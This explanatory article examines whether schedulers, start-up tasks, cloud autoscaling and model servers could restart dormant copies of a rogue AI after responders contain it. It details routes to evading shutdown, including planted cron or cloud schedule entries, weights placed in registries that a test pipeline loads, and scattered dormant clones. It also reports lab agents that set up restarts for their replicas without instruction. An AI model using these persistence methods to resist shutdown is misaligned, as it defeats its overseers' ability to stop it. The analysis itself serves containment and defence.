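# Can automated infrastructure restart dormant copies of a rogue AI?

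## What a stored AI copy needs before it can run again

A dormant copy of an AI model is a set of stored files that no process is running. The largest file holds the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, which have no effect until a program loads them into memory and computes with them. Usually a person starts that program, such as an engineer launching a service or a hobbyist opening an application on a laptop. Computers also start programs automatically at set times, after a crash or when demand rises. This matters when shutting down a rogue agent, an AI agent that runs outside the control of its developer or operator and pursues ends they did not authorise. Responders might stop every running instance but miss a stored copy, which ordinary automation might then start without anyone deciding to.

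The likelihood that automated infrastructure will restart a dormant copy of a rogue AI depends first on how much must be in place before a stored file can run as a working agent.

### Where the concern comes from

In July 2023 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and was then called ARC Evals, turned the idea of AI agents that spread and survive without permission into a testable threat model called "autonomous replication and adaptation". *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) describes it as covering agents that could acquire resources, copy themselves and cope with unfamiliar obstacles. For example, such an agent might earn or steal money and spend it on computing power. In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which, according to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack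 and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), made agents that acquire resources and evade shutdown a separate threat class. Black, Stickland and colleagues then split the ability into four parts for RepliBench, a suite of tests: obtaining resources, taking the model's weights from the developer, setting up a copy on new hardware, and staying there for long periods.

All of this work describes copies that keep running. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) does too, but its account of rogue replication is closer to the question of restarting dormant copies, because it covers instances that an organisation believes it has decommissioned but that keep running without oversight.

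In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, a framework for what to do after an AI system has escaped control, Gruetzemacher (2026) warns that a system under containment might "install dormant clones on distributed devices". In one example, the system splits its weights across many consumer devices before responders contain it, and leaves behind a small program that holds the passwords to them. The program collects news articles and messages. When these indicate that the authorities are lifting their emergency measures, the program issues a prompt that the system wrote in advance, and the scattered pieces start to work together.

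This is an untested thought experiment. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that the computation and delays might be excessive, and that collecting so many passwords would take long planning and strong skills in hacking or persuasion. More relevant to ordinary infrastructure is the same paper's claim that rogue agents that responders have merely disabled would probably restart by default as containment measures relax, though the paper doesn't specify how.

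### Weights, inference server and harness

A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. To get the next token, a program turns the text so far into numbers and combines them with the model's weights in a long series of multiplications and additions. The result is a score for every possible next token. The program uses these scores to pick a token, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the same weights.

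A weight file therefore holds the quantities for a calculation and no means of carrying it out. It has no clock, cannot open a network connection and cannot notice that a machine has rebooted. (Some older file formats can carry program code that runs on loading. Even then another program must open the file first.)

The inference server is the program that does the model's calculations. One widely used example is llama.cpp, a free tool for running models on one's own computer. According to *Open at the Edge, Captured at the Center* (2026), it loads the weights, manages memory, performs the operations that produce each token, and provides an interface for a person or another program to submit text.

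A model by itself only turns input text into output text, so it needs a harness to act as an agent. The harness is the software that runs the model in a loop and gives it tools, instructions and memory. It sends the model a prompt that describes a task and the available tools. If the model's reply contains a tool request, such as a command to run or a web page to fetch, the harness carries it out, appends the result to the text and sends everything back to the model. Anything the agent keeps between sessions is stored in files that the harness reads and writes.

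Researchers define a full copy slightly differently. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) lists the weights, the application code and the runtime environment, which is the supporting software the rest needs to start. Air and colleagues list the weights, the inference server, the harness and the prompt. A dormant copy may well have less than either list requires, since weights alone in a backup qualify as one.

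### The restart chain

Six conditions must hold before a stored copy can run again, roughly in this order: the file is intact, something starts the inference server, suitable hardware is free, the weights load, credentials and network access work, and the harness gives the model a task. If any of the first four fails, the copy stays dormant in the strict sense. If only the fifth or sixth fails, the model is loaded but can't act or has no task, which for a rogue agent is little different from being dormant.

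Large models usually occupy several files, and one missing or damaged file can stop the model from loading. The disk must also still exist, and if the storage is rented, somebody has to keep paying for it. Scattering the weights across many devices, as in Gruetzemacher's scheme, can make a complete copy hard to assemble. Suppose 100 devices each hold a different piece, and each device is reachable 95% of the time. If they drop out independently, all 100 are reachable together only about 0.6% of the time (0.95 to the power of 100), so the scheme would need many spare pieces.

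Next, something must start the inference server. The program has to be on the machine, along with the libraries and graphics drivers it relies on, and then a person or another program has to launch it. Automation most clearly replaces a person at this step, though it can also help with others, such as renting hardware.

AI models differ from ordinary software most clearly in the hardware they need. Most large models run on graphics processors (GPUs), and the weights have to fit in the GPUs' own memory with room left for the text being processed. The largest model that Air and colleagues installed, Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, takes up about 119 gigabytes, and they ran it on two GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. Smaller models from the same family fitted on one. Storing the weights at lower precision reduces the memory needed further. At 4 bits per weight, a model with 7 billion weights needs about 3.5 gigabytes,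 which is why llama.cpp can run such models in the memory of an ordinary computer. The hardware also has to be available, because a copy can't start on a GPU whose memory is already filled by another model.

Then the weights have to load, and this step can fail. When Air and colleagues had AI agents install a model on a second machine, agents based on Claude Opus 4.5 copied the weights in 32 runs and launched the server in 26, but the model answered requests in only 6. For the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 35, 34 and 29, so many of the failures reflected the installing agent's skill. These were first installations. A restart should fail less often on a machine where the copy has already run, because its libraries and settings are in place unless someone has since updated or removed them.

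Even a model that loads correctly needs a network connection and credentials, such as passwords, access keys and login tokens, to act beyond its own machine. It can lose this access while dormant, because tokens expire, administrators change passwords after a break-in, and the server the agent used to contact may have moved. Access is probably the requirement most affected by time, since a weight file on a healthy disk is just as usable after two years.

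Finally, the copy needs a task. An inference server produces nothing without incoming text, so the harness also has to start, find its prompt and memory files, and send the first message. Air and colleagues counted a run as a success once the new copy answered requests, whether or not it went on to act as an agent. They treated launching a new agent on that copy as a stricter test.

If each of the six requirements had an independent 90% chance of being met, all six would be met 53% of the time. This estimate is rough, since the requirements are not independent and wiping one machine would remove most of them at once. A mechanism that keeps retrying will get past temporary failures, such as a busy GPU or a network outage, but it can't restore a deleted file or a revoked key.

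### Four states that look alike from outside

People use "off", "stopped" and "shut down" loosely for models that differ in how much of the chain is already in place and in what is still running.

| State | What exists | What is running | What it takes to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored file | Weights on a disk, perhaps with a harness beside them | Nothing | The whole chain, starting with something that knows the file is there |
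| Stopped service | Weights, an installed server and a record of how to start it | Nothing belonging to the copy | A start command, then hardware and loading |
| Service scaled to zero | Weights, and a service description that a hosting platform keeps active | The platform's own software, but no part of the model | An incoming request or other sign of demand, then hardware and loading |
| Running process that is waiting | A server or harness already in memory | The server, the harness or both | The awaited input |

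A stored file and a stopped service can contain the same weights, but the stopped service also has a record on the machine of what to launch and how. That record makes an unattended restart easy. A program with no information about what a file is for will not turn it into a service.

Scaling to zero saves money by shutting down every instance of a service that nobody is using. The hosting platform keeps the service's address open, so the next request starts a new instance. An operator who lists the running model servers will see none and may conclude that the model is gone, even though the service is still active on the platform. Similar automated reductions are common enough that *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* includes a test scenario in which an automated process periodically scales down deployed services to reclaim resources.

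A waiting process is still running, so it isn't dormant. A model loaded in memory occupies many gigabytes while idle and can respond as soon as input arrives. A harness can wait using far less memory, as a small program that wakes occasionally to check for work. Either one appears in a list of running processes. The distinction matters to anyone searching for a copy, because a file at rest produces none of the signs of a self-copying agent that Air and colleagues list: large file transfers, unusual GPU activity, new server processes and network scanning.

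Gruetzemacher's example combines two of these states. The copy is dormant, with its weights stored as files, but the small program that reads the news has to keep running, so the arrangement as a whole is not dormant.

### Size and speed

A 119-gigabyte (952-gigabit) weight file takes about 16 minutes to transfer over a connection that carries 1 gigabit a second. At 100 megabits a second, closer to a home connection, it takes more than two and a half hours, and at 10 gigabits a second about a minute and a half. Real transfers run somewhat slower than the nominal rate.

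In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence said that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a small worm across a network. The article adds that moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network would probably generate a lot of suspicious traffic. This is a good objection to copies that spread, but it applies much less to a copy that is already in place. Weights on a machine's own disk only have to be read into memory. At 3 gigabytes a second, an ordinary speed for a solid-state drive, reading about 120 gigabytes takes about 40 seconds.

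Once loaded, the model may still be slow. For each token the processor has to read the weights that take part in the calculation, and on ordinary computers that reading, more than the arithmetic, often sets the pace. A ceiling on speed follows:

tokens per second ≈ gigabytes read per second ÷ gigabytes of weights used per token

Many recent large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B, for example, uses roughly 10 billion of its 122 billion. At about one byte per weight, each token requires reading some 10 gigabytes. A machine without enough memory to hold the model might have to read those weights from its disk at just under 4 gigabytes a second, which gives around 0.39 tokens a second. At that rate, 1,000 tokens, or about 750 English words, take about 43 minutes.

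Better hardware can run a large model much faster. *Achieving Cloud-Grade SLOs for Local Mixture-of-Experts Inference through CPU-GPU Hybrid Design* (2026) reports about 16 tokens a second for DeepSeek-V3, a very large open model, on a system that divides the work between ordinary processors and GPUs. At that speed, 1,000 tokens take just over a minute. The system also needs around 20 seconds to read an 8,000-token prompt before it produces its first word, and a restarted agent would face this delay each time it read a long set of notes afresh.

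Agents use many tokens, and a job that takes 100,000 of them would last about an hour and three-quarters at 16 tokens a second and about three days at 0.39. Slowness hardly matters to the restart, since a copy that has been idle for months loses little by taking another hour to begin. But it limits what the copy can do afterwards and gives responders more time to notice a machine running at full load for no obvious reason.

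### Copies that carry weights and agents on hosted models

Many agents have no weights of their own. They consist of a harness, prompts, memory files, and a key for sending requests to a model on a company's servers. METR's 2023 framework already covered agents both with and without their own weights. It did not require an AI system to be able to steal its own weights, and its sample tasks included setting up an open model on a rented server and writing an agent that used OpenAI's hosted models.

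An agent that uses a hosted model needs much less to restart. Its files might total 10 megabytes, about one twelve-thousandth of the 119 gigabytes above, and would cross a 1-gigabit connection in under a tenth of a second. It needs no GPU and avoids most of the hardware and loading problems, because the provider's model is already running. In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) measured the general difference in a sealed test network. Copies that had to serve their own model worked in 68.8% of tries, compared with 93.8% for copies that could use a model running elsewhere.

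If the provider closes the account or revokes the key that stored copies rely on, all of those copies become useless at once, including any that nobody has found. Copies that carry their own weights don't depend on such a key, so anyone fighting them must track them down one at a time. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar weakness in agents whose accounts and computing power come from a human sponsor, which can be halted by stopping the process or revoking the credentials. According to the paper, an agent can resume elsewhere without human help only if it can obtain a new machine and move its keys, policies and memory there. A dormant agent would need to arrange this beforehand or leave it to another program.

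For now, most of the best models are hosted. Air and colleagues could not have Claude or GPT models copy themselves, because these models cannot access their own weights, so the agents installed an open Qwen model instead. A rogue version of a leading commercial model would first have to steal or recreate its weights, then find hardware able to run them. Dormant copies that include weights are therefore much easier to imagine for open-weight models, which anyone can download.

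A stored copy that uses an open-weight model could keep only a harness and a note of which model to download. In some of Air and colleagues' test runs, agents fetched the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models, instead of transferring them from the first machine. A copy stored this way would be almost as small as an agent on a hosted model and would need no key from a commercial provider, but it would still need a suitable GPU and about 16 minutes to transfer the weights. A harness can also switch models. If a provider cuts off the hosted model, an open model on another machine can take over the same prompts and memory files. The restarted agent then has the old agent's task and records but runs on a different, usually weaker, model.

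## What counts as an unattended trigger

Computers constantly issue start commands like the one an inference server needs, usually because somebody configured them to under certain conditions. Whether one of those commands could restart a dormant copy depends on what the command refers to and what is running to issue it.

### Condition, watcher and action

A trigger makes a machine carry out an action when a condition holds. Windows has triggers built in. Microsoft's *Task Triggers* defines a trigger as a set of criteria that, when met, starts a task, and its *Task Scheduler Overview* uses "action" for the work the task performs, such as running a program. For a dormant copy, the action would be starting the inference server, the harness or both.

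A process, called the watcher, also has to check the condition. Most definitions leave it out because the surrounding software provides it. In database research, for example, *Declarative Semantics for Active Rules* describes rules made up of an event that sets the rule off, a condition to test, and an action to perform if the condition is true. The rules don't include a watcher because the database program does the watching. With a dormant copy, the watcher needs its own name because it has to be running while the copy is not.

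OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents on a user's own computer, keeps all three parts separate. Its *Automation schedules* describes "condition watchers", short scripts that run on a schedule and wake the agent only if they return true. One example checks whether the automated tests on a software change have produced a new result. A watcher can run as often as every 30 seconds, or 2,880 times a day, and doesn't itself have to call the model if every check returns false. It can keep up to 16 kilobytes of notes between checks. A watcher can therefore be small and simple even when the model it would wake needs several GPUs.

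Triggers differ mainly in their conditions.

| Condition | Example | What has to be watching |
|---|---|---|
| A time | Every night at two o'clock | A scheduler that reads the clock |
| A start-up | A computer boots or a user logs on | The operating system |
| A failure | A program crashes | A supervising program, on the same machine or elsewhere |
| A rise in demand | Requests arrive for a service with no running instance | The hosting platform |
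| A missing signal | Nobody has checked in for a week | A process that remembers the last signal and reads the clock |
| A message from another process | A web request, an email or a change to a code repository | A program that listens for messages |

The boundaries between the six rows are not sharp. A rise in demand consists of messages, but the platform reacts to their number, and the senders need not know that a stored copy exists. A failure and a missing signal can have the same cause, since a crashed program also stops sending signals. However, a watcher can detect the crash itself as an event, whereas only a process waiting for a signal can detect that it is missing. Microsoft also lists a trigger that fires when a computer becomes idle, which fits none of the six rows well. It might suit a copy that needs a free GPU.

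The same task can have several triggers. Scheduled tasks in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can start at a set time, when another program calls them, or when something changes in a code repository, and a single task can use all three. Disabling one trigger may therefore leave others that can still restart a dormant copy.

### Why the restart has to come from outside the copy

The case for thinking that dormant copies return only under particular circumstances has four premises:

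1. Weights execute nothing.
2. The event that restarts a dormant copy must therefore come from outside it.
3. Machines produce such events without a human decision.
4. An event restarts a given copy only if the resulting action points to that copy and can obtain hardware for it.

A copy therefore restarts unattended only if someone or something linked it to a trigger beforehand, or if existing automation happens to include it. There is a reasonable objection to each premise.

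One objection to the first premise is that some model files contain code as well as numbers. The developers of TensorFlow, a widely used machine-learning library, warn in their security policy that its "models are programs". CERT/CC, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, repeats this warning and cites Pickle, a still-common Python format that can contain code. *DITTO* (2026) examined 10,023 recent and popular repositories on Hugging Face and found Pickle-based models in 929 (9.3%). Hugging Face's own scanners labelled only 21 of 8,859 such files unsafe.

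*PickleFuzzer* (2026) explains that whoever writes a Pickle file can choose what its code does. That code runs only when the file is loaded, so stored weights still can't start on their own. But a single load could both start a model and set up a scheduled task that starts it again later. An investigator who carelessly opens a suspicious file could therefore create a trigger that wasn't there before.

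Much of the persistence of agents that run for days comes from the software around the model, so these agents conflict less with the second premise than they seem to. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) describes an experiment in which a coding agent worked autonomously for tens of hours. A controlling program opened every session with the message "Begin" and reset the session each hour. The model often declared itself finished and waited for a reply, so the program sent a message telling it to continue. If even a loaded model often stops until more input arrives, a stored one cannot start by itself.

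Agents can arrange their own future work. *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (2026) describes a system called Hive in which a coding agent can register a recurring job for itself. Agents set up this way sometimes stopped silently, so the production version moved all scheduling out of the agent and into the operating system. Even the self-scheduling agent had to use cron, a standard scheduling program. The agent wrote the cron entry while it was running, and cron then started the job at each scheduled time.

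A deeper version of the objection is that future systems might have a drive of their own. Shkolnikov (2026), in *Artificial Id*, observes that current models rely on external mechanisms to determine when work should begin, and proposes an internal component that would decide whether an agent's behaviour should continue, stop or change. His experiment used a 20-parameter controller to steer a simulated bacterium, a far simpler system than a language model. Such a drive would also be a computation, so it would have no effect unless it was already running. It therefore could not start a dormant copy stored as a file, though it might make a running agent harder to stop.

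Setting up a general rule and choosing to run a particular copy now are separate decisions, and they can be years apart. The objection to the third premise treats them as one. It holds that a human decision lies somewhere in the history of every restart, because somebody wrote the schedule or at least installed the software that came with it. That is true of most ordinary automation, but the decision it identifies is the earlier one. Anthropic makes much the same distinction for its scheduled tasks. When a trigger fires, it shows only that an authorised session on the account stored the prompt earlier. According to Anthropic's documentation, the prompt is "not live user input" and cannot serve as consent to anything the agent does during the run.

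A person may not have decided to create the rule either. A user can ask Claude to create a scheduled task in conversation, and OpenClaw's agents offer to turn a repeated job into a schedule. OpenClaw's *How automations work* describes a confirmation step before the agent creates the job, so a person is involved in the set-up. A rogue agent with enough access to the operating system could bypass such a product and write a schedule entry directly. A restart therefore counts as unattended if no person chooses to run the copy when the trigger fires, regardless of who set the trigger.

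The fourth premise is the weakest. An action can start a copy without naming it. NVIDIA's *Model Management*, the documentation for its Triton inference server, describes a default mode in which the server tries to load every model in its repository, a folder of models, when it starts. A copy in that folder would load even if no instruction mentioned it. So "points to" has to include pointing to a place that contains the copy, and an organisation may have many such places. An unrelated agent that finds the file and runs it on its own initiative is a harder case, because nothing connected that agent to the copy beforehand. This is an exception to the conclusion, at least while such agents are running freely on the same machines.

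Hardware is a firmer limit. Štěpán Davidovič notes in *Distributed Periodic Scheduling with Cron*, a chapter on Google's internal scheduling service, that a job may be delayed when a datacentre lacks the resources for it. Triton marks a model that it can't load as unavailable. A trigger on an ordinary office server could fire every night for a year without loading a model that needs two large GPUs. Hardware is much less of an obstacle on a machine built for serving models.

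### Something has to be running

If a restart needs a process that checks for the trigger condition, then a population of copies with a working trigger is not wholly dormant, because that process must be running even when all the weights are idle on disks. Davidovič points out that when a machine is off, neither its scheduler nor the jobs the scheduler launches can run. Similarly, OpenClaw's schedules fire only while the Gateway, a program that runs separately from the model, is running.

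A running process is easier to find than an idle file, but how much this helps responders depends on whose process it is. The news-reading program in Gruetzemacher's thought experiment serves only as a trigger, so it doesn't belong on the machine, and ending it disables that trigger unless something else restarts it.

A rogue agent could also rely on a watcher that was already there, such as a scheduler. Nearly every server has one, so its presence is not evidence of a rogue copy. The agent would only have to add an entry to the scheduler's list, perhaps one line of text, and that entry is as inert as the weights. None of the agent's own processes would have to be running. It would be "not wholly dormant" only in the sense that it depends on a process someone else runs.

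That process may belong to a cloud provider. Anthropic's scheduled tasks normally run on Anthropic's own infrastructure and continue when the user's laptop is closed, so searching the laptop for a suspicious process would find nothing. Responders also can't simply switch off a scheduler that thousands of other jobs depend on. Davidovič describes cron at Google as a basic service whose outages have a wide impact, and gives a monthly payroll run as an example of a job that must not be skipped. Google runs several copies of the scheduler in different parts of a datacentre so that it survives partial failures, which protects every scheduled job, including any that would restart a rogue AI.

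The provider can remove a single entry or close an account without affecting anyone else's jobs. Customers also have some control. For example, the owner of a Team or Enterprise account with Anthropic can turn off scheduled tasks for all members, which stops the existing ones. So the watcher's size and importance are not a serious obstacle once responders know which account holds the trigger. Before that, they have to search for it among a very large number of legitimate entries, on systems they may not control.

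The watcher can miss the moment when its condition is first met and act later, so it doesn't have to run continuously. Davidovič gives the example of anacron, a relative of cron for computers that are often switched off. It records when each job last ran and tries to launch the ones it missed, but it handles only jobs that run once a day or less often. OpenClaw also keeps its schedules on disk and reschedules overdue agent jobs after a restart. Stopping the watcher but leaving its records in place may therefore only delay the dormant copy's restart until the watcher runs again.

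### Planted and incidental triggers

A planted trigger is one that a person or agent set up to restart a particular copy. An incidental trigger is ordinary automation that would restart a copy even though nobody set it up for that purpose. The mechanism can be identical in both cases. For example, an intruder might add a start-up task that launches an inference server so that the model comes back after every reboot. An engineer might add the same task to bring the company's chatbot back after a power cut, without knowing that a rogue agent has been using the chatbot's weights.

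Planted triggers are an old problem in computer security. *Scheduled Task/Job* (2017), an entry in the catalogue of attackers' methods kept by the American non-profit MITRE, covers intruders who schedule programs to run at start-up or at intervals so that their software persists. With the right credentials, an intruder can also schedule a task on another machine. In one listed example, a series of destructive attacks in Poland in 2025, the attackers scheduled tasks on network security devices to run their scripts every week. AI agents have done something similar, though only in a laboratory. In two of their contained test runs, Guan and colleagues saw an agent arrange automatic restarts for its replica without any instruction to do so.

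Distinguishing planted from incidental triggers is useful mainly because they call for different evidence. A planted trigger requires an agent that had the skill, access and inclination to set it, whereas an incidental one requires only that a copy is stored where existing automation will run it. MITRE recommends looking for new or changed tasks that involve unusual users or unfamiliar programs. This could catch a planted trigger but would probably miss an incidental one, which an authorised employee created long before the incident and which has worked normally ever since. Deleting an incidental trigger may also break a legitimate service, so it is often better to remove the copy from its reach.

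### Hard cases

One common borderline case is a backup system that automatically restores a rogue agent's weights after responders delete them. This isn't a restart trigger, because the system has only copied a file and no program has loaded it. The restore meets the first condition in the restart chain, that a copy exists, but none of the later ones. It becomes dangerous, however, if it returns the file to a folder from which a server loads every file it finds.

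Restoring a whole machine image could restart a rogue copy without anyone intending it. An image is a snapshot of a computer's disk, including the operating system, the installed programs and their settings. If the rogue agent was on the machine when the snapshot was made, the image may contain the weights, the inference server and a start-up task that runs the server with those weights. Windows can start a task whenever the system boots, so the first boot after the restore could restart the copy. A person may well have ordered the restore, perhaps as part of the clean-up, but the restart still counts as unattended because that person did not intend to run the copy. Whether the trigger was planted depends on who wrote the start-up task.

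A test pipeline that loads every model in a company's registry (its central store of models) is the clearest incidental trigger. Suppose the pipeline runs each night, sends each model some standard questions and records the answers. If a rogue agent's weights were in the registry, they would run every night. However, the pipeline supplies its own prompts and would not normally start the agent's harness or open its memory files. The model would answer the test questions without its tools or its old task, and then be unloaded. This restarts the model, which is only a small part of restarting the agent. The restart would be more serious if the pipeline tested models as agents, with network access and permission to run commands.

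The two kinds of trigger can also mix. A rogue agent might put its weights in the registry because it knows that the pipeline loads everything there. The trigger would still be incidental, since the pipeline's owners built it for testing, but the placement would be deliberate. Checking the scheduler for suspicious entries would not reveal this, but a record of who uploaded the model might. Whether a stored model gets loaded also depends on the server's settings. In one of Triton's modes, the server loads only the models that somebody has named. In another, it checks the repository periodically and loads new models without a restart. NVIDIA advises against that mode in production because the server might read a model while its files are still changing.

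A computer that is switched off has no working trigger in its software. Its schedules are suspended, but may resume when someone turns it on for an unrelated reason. Many computers, however, keep a clock or a network adapter powered while the rest of the machine is off, and the owner can set these to act as triggers, switching the computer on at a chosen hour or when a particular network message arrives. A machine with no power at all needs somebody to reconnect it.

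If a hobbyist downloads a rogue model's weights, opens them in an application on a home computer and starts a conversation, the restart is attended because a person chose to run that model, even if the hobbyist doesn't know where it came from. If the same hobbyist merely logs on, and a task set to run at logon starts the model in the background, the restart is unattended, even though a person's action triggered it. A downloaded Pickle file can lead to both kinds of restart if it contains code that adds such a logon task. The hobbyist chooses the first run, and the task starts the later ones.

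## Scheduled jobs and start-up tasks

Time and start-up are among the simplest conditions for running a program automatically. According to MITRE, every major operating system has tools for scheduling programs. A task that starts a model when somebody logs on is one entry in a list the operating system keeps.

### A stored table and a service that reads it

A scheduler consists of a file, called a table, and a background service. The table lists jobs with a time and a command for each, and the service reads it and starts each job when it is due. The usual example on Linux is cron. According to its manual page, *cron(8)* (Vixie, Mašláňová and colleagues, 2013), the service checks every stored table for jobs that need to run in the current minute. It also picks up changes to the tables without a restart, so a new entry can take effect almost at once. Cron runs commands regardless of their purpose,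 so it would launch an inference server just as it launches a backup.

Windows works in much the same way. According to Microsoft's *About the Task Scheduler*, its scheduling service starts whenever the operating system does. Microsoft also says that a single task can have up to 48 triggers.

Many Linux systems also use systemd, the program that starts and supervises most other services. Its timers can fire on a calendar date or a set time after the machine boots. The systemd project's *systemd.timer(5)* (2025) explains that if the job is still running when its timer fires, systemd doesn't start a second instance. An hourly timer would therefore do nothing while a model server was running, and would restart it within an hour if it stopped. Cron doesn't check whether the job is already running, so an hourly cron job might try to load a second copy of a large model into GPU memory that the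 first already fills.

Start-up tasks run when a machine boots rather than at a set time. The operating system starts each service that an administrator or installer has marked for start-up, usually including the scheduler. Rebooting a machine therefore clears an intruder's programs from memory but also runs every start-up task again.

### The location of the schedule

Cron's schedule tables are normally stored on the same machine as the programs they start. Wiping that machine removes both, unless a backup or disk image preserved them. Cron can also use tables on a shared network drive, where a one-line file names the machine that should run the jobs. If that machine breaks down, the tables survive, but no other machine runs the jobs until someone changes the name in the file.

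A schedule in a cloud account runs independently of the customer's machines. Google Cloud's *Scheduling a VM instance to start and stop* describes schedules for virtual machines, which are rented shares of a physical computer that behave like separate computers. A customer can attach one schedule to up to 1,000 machines. At the set time, Google's software boots a machine that is switched off, which an ordinary scheduler on that machine could not do. The schedule continues indefinitely unless the customer enters an end date.

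That arrangement still needs the original machine's disk, but a cloud schedule can also create new machines. Google Cloud's *Scaling based on schedules* explains how to schedule the minimum size of a group of machines. In one example, a group that can shrink to zero has at least 10 machines from 8.30 every weekday morning. In another, the customer asks for at least 30 machines for one day, 30 January 2030. Until then the machines need not exist, but the account must stay open and keep the group's settings and the disk image from which Google builds each machine. If that image contained a model and a start-up task to run it, the model could start on machines created after responders finished their search.

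Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a more general scheduler. According to AWS's *What is Amazon EventBridge Scheduler?*, customers can use it to call more than 6,000 operations across over 270 AWS services without maintaining a machine. One of these operations starts a virtual machine. The scheduler also retries failed calls, up to a limit the customer sets. AWS's *Amazon EventBridge Scheduler adds 619 new SDK API actions* (2026) describes an expansion that lets customers schedule changes in the capacity behind Lambda, a service that runs programs on demand.

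In GraphLattice's *Cloud Scheduler persistence*, a training exercise for security staff, an intruder adds a job to a Google Cloud account. Because the job is stored in the account, it keeps running after reboots and key changes, and a clean-up that stops one run does not prevent the next. The exercise is not evidence that intruders often do this. The account is also where such a job is most vulnerable. Google Cloud warns that machine schedules might stop without notice if customers revoke the permissions of the service that runs them.

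Scheduled build pipelines fall into the same category. Software teams use services such as GitHub Actions and GitLab to compile and test their code, often every night. The hosting company stores the schedule with the project and can supply a temporary machine for each run, so the pipeline would keep running even if every developer's laptop were lost. The standard machines usually have no GPU and limit each run to a few hours at most. A pipeline would therefore be more likely to restart a large model indirectly, by using stored cloud credentials to start a GPU machine elsewhere.

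### Runs missed while a machine is off

Cron runs only the jobs scheduled for the current minute, so it skips any job whose time passed while the computer was off. If a job is scheduled for 3 a.m. on the first of each month and the computer is off at that time, the job won't run until the next month.

Other schedulers, such as anacron, can run jobs that were missed. Anacron exits once it has run whatever is overdue, so it doesn't have to stay in memory, but another program has to launch it from time to time (*anacron(8)*, Schwarz, Tzur and colleagues, 2012).

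Systemd and Windows can also run missed jobs, but only if someone turns the option on. With it on, systemd stores the time of the last run on disk and, if the timer missed at least one run, starts the job when the timer next becomes active. Several missed runs produce a single start, so a machine that had been switched off for a year would start a model scheduled to run monthly just once to catch up. In Windows, a late task waits in a queue for 10 minutes by default, according to Microsoft's *TaskSettings.StartWhenAvailable*. After a computer wakes from sleep, systemd handles calendar timers that came due while it was asleep, even without the option. On suitable hardware, a timer can also wake the computer.

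These defaults make incidental triggers less reliable than planted ones, because someone planning a restart could set a job to make up missed runs, which an engineer may never have done for a routine job. A skipped job still gets another chance at its next date, but some jobs never run at all. *systemd.timer(5)* gives the example of a laptop with a weekly backup and a random delay of up to five days. If the laptop draws a delay of four days and its owner restarts it more often than every four days, the delay begins again each time and the backup never happens. An entry that names a model is therefore weak evidence that the entry would start it.

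### How malware has used schedules

MITRE's ATT&CK catalogue provides the best public evidence that intruders use scheduled jobs to bring their software back. Its cron page lists 19 malicious programs, groups and campaigns. Where the entries describe the job in any detail, the job usually fetched or restarted a small program.

Kinsing, malware that attacked servers running containers (isolated packages of software), is a clear case of fetching. Aqua Security, a security company, reported in 2020 that Kinsing's set-up script added a cron job that downloaded and ran the script again every minute. The script also downloaded and started the main Kinsing program and removed competing malware. An administrator who deleted the program but missed the cron entry could expect it back within about a minute, as long as the download server still worked. MITRE ATT&CK records that Kinsing ran a cryptocurrency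 miner. Rocke, a group that also mined cryptocurrency, used a cron job to download and run files from a server it controlled.

The Linux version of GoldMax, a program that gives intruders remote access, added a cron entry that ran at every reboot. The Gentlemen, a ransomware program that MITRE added to the list more recently, did the same with a 60-second delay. Both relied on a file already on the disk, so they are closer to a dormant copy than Kinsing is.

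One case involves an AI agent, Claude Code. During a breach of Mexican government systems, the human attacker told it to alter a script used by cron so that the script would add a login key for the administrator's account. The aim was to gain access to the machine, not to restart a model.

None of the 19 entries describes a scheduled job that started an AI model. They show that one forgotten line in a scheduling table can undo a clean-up, which applies directly to AI, but the hardware requirements differ. Kinsing could run on almost any server it infected, while a 119-gigabyte model can't run at a useful speed on most of those servers. The model also takes longer to download. If the transfer takes about 16 minutes, a job that starts a new download every minute would start 15 more before the first finished.

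### Schedulers in agent products

Several AI agent products now include their own schedulers, which store a prompt for a set time where an ordinary scheduler would store a command. At that time, the harness opens a session or uses an existing one, adds the prompt and sends the text to a model, normally one that a provider is already running. The agent resumes work without anything loading stored weights.

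*Cron and background tasks*, an online guide based on reading the products' source code, compares four products. OpenAI's Codex runs its background tasks in the cloud and prepares an environment with the right tools, credentials and code for each run. Claude Code has a local scheduler and can also run tasks on Anthropic's infrastructure. Its local jobs normally disappear when the session ends, but a user can have them saved to a file so that they survive a restart. If several windows are open, one runs the schedule and another takes over if the first crashes. According to the guide, recurring local jobs expire by default.

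OpenClaw can run each job in a separate session that has none of the user's conversation history. According to the guide, a job also keeps the set of skills (the agent's tools and abilities) that existed when the user created it. This matters more for a clean-up because, if the guide is right, removing a dangerous skill from the agent would not remove it from jobs already scheduled. Hermes, an open-source agent, checks each scheduled prompt for signs of an attack, such as instructions to read password files, before storing it. Its developers treat scheduled prompts as a sensitive entry point because the agent will act on them with full privileges while the user is away.

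These products provide more of what a restart needs than cron does, because their schedules already contain the agent's task. Cron can launch a harness, but someone must have stored the task separately. Like any agent on a hosted model, the restarted agent needs no GPU of its own, only a working account with the provider.

### A monthly job that must start a large model

Suppose a company's cloud account contains a switched-off virtual machine. Its disk holds the 119-gigabyte Qwen model that Air and colleagues used, and the machine has the two GPUs the model needs. Start-up tasks on the disk launch the inference server and a harness. A schedule in the account boots the machine at 3 a.m. on the first of each month and stops it at 9 a.m.

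| Link in the restart chain | What the schedule supplies | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The file is intact | Nothing | The disk must still exist, and so must the key to it if it is encrypted |
| Something starts the server | The boot | The start-up task has to launch the server |
| Suitable hardware is free | A request for the machine | Free GPUs, the account's limits and payment |
| The weights load | Nothing | The server, drivers and model files must still work together |
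| Credentials and network access work | Nothing | Keys may have expired during the month |
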